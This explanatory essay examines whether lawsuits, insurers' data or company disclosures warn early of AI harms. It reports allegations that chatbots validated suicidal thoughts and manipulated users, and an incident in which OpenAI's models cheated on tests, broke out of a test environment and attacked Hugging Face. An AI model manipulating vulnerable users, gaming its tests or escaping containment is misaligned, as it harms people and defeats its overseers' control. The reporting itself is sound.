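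None of the four predictions comes with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The lawyers also have some control over whether their prediction comes true, because they decide how many suits to file. A better question would be whether an independent reviewer, reading a fixed sample of chatbot conversations, will find more dangerous answers in 2027 than in 2026.

### The chatbot self-harm suits

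The deaths that families blame on chatbots are probably the clearest example so far of an AI harm that lawsuits brought to public attention. Everything below about the chatbots' role is an allegation. The main cases against one company ended in settlements, and those against another were still pending in December 2026.

Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer (Character Technologies), its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reported that they also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*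 (Nolan, 2026) described the agreements as "in principle". The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The case had lasted fifteen months, and no jury had considered whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on 26 August. According to their law firm, Edelson, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o encouraged him to depend on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI blocked conversations when users asked for copyrighted material but chose not to when they talked about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published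 a post about safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If those warnings exist, they are evidence that an outsider could hardly obtain except through a court.

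On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge brought 13 cases together, including one over a murder-suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists each suit with its own case number, so an analyst can still count them separately. By July there were about two dozen. The harms that plaintiffs allege have also become more varied:

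- In June another mother sued over her daughter's death (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026)).
- In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).
- In the same month, two adults alleged that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had caused them to suffer psychosis, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

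OpenAI denies responsibility. In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

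Regulators mostly acted after the families had sued. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The states accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety and of collecting children's data without proper consent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

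Garcia's suit came about six months before Adam Raine's death and eleven months before the federal inquiry. Anyone who had read it as a warning about chatbots in general, and not only about Character.AI, would have had time to act. The warning was in what the complaint described. A count of lawsuits would have missed it, because one new suit in October 2024 would not have triggered any sensible alarm.

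This example is easy to pick now that similar cases have followed. A fairer test would take every lawsuit from 2024 that alleged a new kind of serious AI harm and count how many were followed within two years by at least three similar incidents involving other companies' systems. If 2 out of 40 were, regulators would be right to treat a single complaint as little more than a reason to ask questions.

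The growing number of suits is also weak evidence that ChatGPT became more dangerous in 2026. Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, and suits over that model could keep arriving for years however safe its successors are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also reported that recent updates had cut responses that broke its rules by 65 to 80 percent in several areas of mental health, as Atherton notes. Yet the number of suits against it grew from about eight in November 2025 to about two dozen by July 2026. OpenAI was assessing its own product, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

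Some of the people harmed lived outside the United States. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, was from Lebanon, and the woman with epilepsy was a Chinese national. Dividing these suits by the number of American users would therefore overstate the rate.

### Intrusions during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 the public learned about a very different failure from company announcements rather than a court case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had done it. The breach was serious,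 but the immediate damage was limited.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, along with a technical report. METR, which evaluates AI models, released its own investigation the same day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses models that cheated to score well, difficult tasks that gave them no safe way to stop, and how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests. A plaintiff could not have supplied these details at the start of a lawsuit, because the evidence was inside OpenAI.

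Anthropic, Meta, Google and British government testers also disclosed intrusions during tests in 2026. These disclosures are encouraging, but OpenAI's is weak evidence that developers reveal failures nobody else has noticed, because it came five days after the victim had gone public.

The lawsuits that states filed on 14 October cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Someone who followed only the courts would have learned of the intrusion 90 days after it became public.

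### Which record came first

The table compares the best-documented case of costly wrong advice, the first wrongful-death suit over each of three chatbots, and the best-documented intrusion by an AI agent.

| | When it happened | First public record | Delay | Later records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's fare advice | 11 November 2022 | Tribunal decision, 14 February 2024 | 15 months | – |
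| *Garcia* (Character.AI) | February 2024 | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 8 months | Federal inquiry, September 2025 |
| *Raine* (ChatGPT) | 11 April 2025 | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | 4.5 months | OpenAI's post, same day; its data, October 2025; state suits, 2026 |
| *Gavalas* (Gemini) | October 2025 | Lawsuit, March 2026 | 5 months | – |
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 2026 | Victim's announcement, 16 July 2026 | About two weeks at most | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July; state suits, 14 October |

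Whether a lawsuit or another public report comes first seems to depend on who has the evidence and what they gain by publishing it. A grieving family may find a relative's chatbot conversations on a phone and has a reason to sue, while the developer has little reason to publicise them. A hacked company can see the attack in its own systems and may need to tell its customers quickly.

The choice of cases favours the courts, since three of the five rows had to be lawsuits. In other cases, the company admits something before it is sued. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly the week before Edelson filed its suits. To find out how often each source comes first, a researcher could pool incidents from court filings, news, company disclosures and regulators' files, draw 100 at random, and look up when each one first appeared in each source.

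### Why rare catastrophes escape the method

A catastrophe may have no earlier losses to study. If a failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, ten years of data have a 90 percent chance of containing no example of it. An analyst would then be fitting a model to data that don't include the event it is meant to predict.

Many of the losses could also arrive at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one model could affect a large part of the economy. The first claims would then arrive during the disaster. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario with about $100 billion in direct damage, which could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers then withdrew cover. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario, not a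 forecast, and that some people in the industry think such warnings are overstated.

Very large losses also exceed what anyone can pay. OpenAI's insurance reportedly stops at about $300 million, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers' records would therefore show the same $300 million payment for a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion one. Premiums don't reflect the larger losses either, because a $300 million policy is priced only on the first $300 million of harm. An article in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its developer, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher.

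Insurers' records will stop including some kinds of losses before those losses become catastrophic. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from their policies, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Large AI companies may also insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A captive's losses would not appear in ordinary insurers' records.

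Near misses are the most promising source of warning, but they rarely give anyone grounds to sue. Hugging Face suffered a real break-in. If someone had stopped OpenAI's models after they escaped the test environment but before they reached another company, there would have been no victim, even though the failure inside OpenAI would have been almost the same. The federal incident database that CSIS has proposed could record such cases because it is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of dangerous events from pilots and others, even when nobody was hurt.

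Financial markets could provide a different kind of forecast. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Investors put up money that goes to the developer if a defined disaster happens, and in return they receive regular payments, much like insurance premiums. If investors would lose everything in a disaster and the bond paid 4 percentage points a year more than a safe bond, they would break even when the yearly chance of disaster was just under 4 percent. Their actual estimate would probably be lower, since part of the payment compensates them for taking the risk. A sudden jump from 4 to 8 points would still be worth investigating, although it could mean that investors had become more nervous in general.

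### Can insurers see AI harm coming?

Supporters of AI insurance think insurers will become good forecasters because they lose money when they are wrong. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance gives private companies a reason to measure and predict risk more accurately, though they doubt it will work unless the law also holds AI companies liable. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that cover will grow as cyber insurance did.

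Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). They describe a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in 2012, when many people in government and industry expected insurers to collect data on attacks, discover which defences worked and reward customers who used them. Insurers mostly failed to do this. Companies hid many incidents, and attackers changed their methods. The surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

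Insurers also found it hard to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue and industry. If AI insurers do the same, two removals companies with equal revenue will pay the same premium even if only one checks its chatbot's answers, so their premiums won't reflect the difference in risk.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk lacks a history of losses, and that this matters less for AI than it did for nuclear power because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. Trout works for an AI insurance firm but did the research before joining it, without its funding. He also says that cyber insurers have improved, and that they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain defences, such as requiring a second proof of identity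 at login.

Trout's best evidence of forecasting comes from nuclear insurance in the 1970s. Insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. He says the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The estimates differ so much that even one accident can help decide between them. Under a Poisson model, the probability of exactly one serious incident in 400 years of combined reactor operation is 37 percent on the insurers' estimate and 2 percent on the government's.

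This result is impressive, but it concerns the level of a fairly stable risk. Reactors run for decades, while a developer can replace a chatbot's model within months. An early warning system has to detect changes in risk, so the ransomware surge is a better test. In 2019, insurers had claims data and a strong financial interest in spotting the surge, but missed it. US cyber insurance prices also rose fastest about a year after losses peaked relative to premiums.

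Trout accepts that rapid change is a serious problem, and the two sides are close on other points too. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) accept that insurers may be able to build reliable models of self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. They also think that crude prices can keep insurers solvent, and Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable. But profits don't show that an insurer predicted its losses, because an insurer that reprices every policy once a year can make money by adjusting its prices after losses occur.

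They disagree more about prevention. Trout treats insurers' agreement on certain security measures as a sign that insurers have found lasting defences. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work, partly because lawyers discourage investigators from recording which defences were in place. Trout recognises the same problem, and all three want the law to require more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want the government to collect the data directly. Congress passed a law requiring reports of major cyber incidents only in 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches.

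On present evidence, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case about chatbots and AI agents, at least on timing. Some of their support comes from Trout and colleagues, who report that nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

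Insurers could test their own forecasts without publishing their prices. At the start of each year, they would send a regulator a sealed estimate of claims per million chatbot conversations. Two years later, the regulator would compare the estimate with the claims that had arrived and with a simple forecast that the rate would match the previous year's. If most insurers beat the simple forecast for several years, including a year when the rate changed sharply, Trout's side would have strong support. Results from years when the rate barely changed would prove little, because the simple forecast would do well too.

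A second experiment would check whether tests of AI systems predict claims. Suppose an insurer tests the chatbots of 1,000 customers but doesn't use the results to choose customers or set prices. It then splits the customers into two groups with equal numbers of conversations, one with better scores and one with worse. If the worse group makes 30 claims in the following year and the better group makes 10, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 400 times, assuming the claims are independent. If each group makes about 20, the scores probably measure something other than the risk of a claim.

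To test whether a safeguard prevents harm, an insurer could require it from a randomly chosen half of its customers this year and from the rest next year, then compare the two groups' harms during the first year. The safeguard might be a human check on answers about contracts. Comparing companies by their premiums or number of safeguards would not be enough, since careful companies may adopt safeguards more readily. The insurer would also have to count harms that customers settled themselves. Otherwise a safeguard that only helped companies settle quietly would look as good as one that stopped a chatbot from giving wrong answers.
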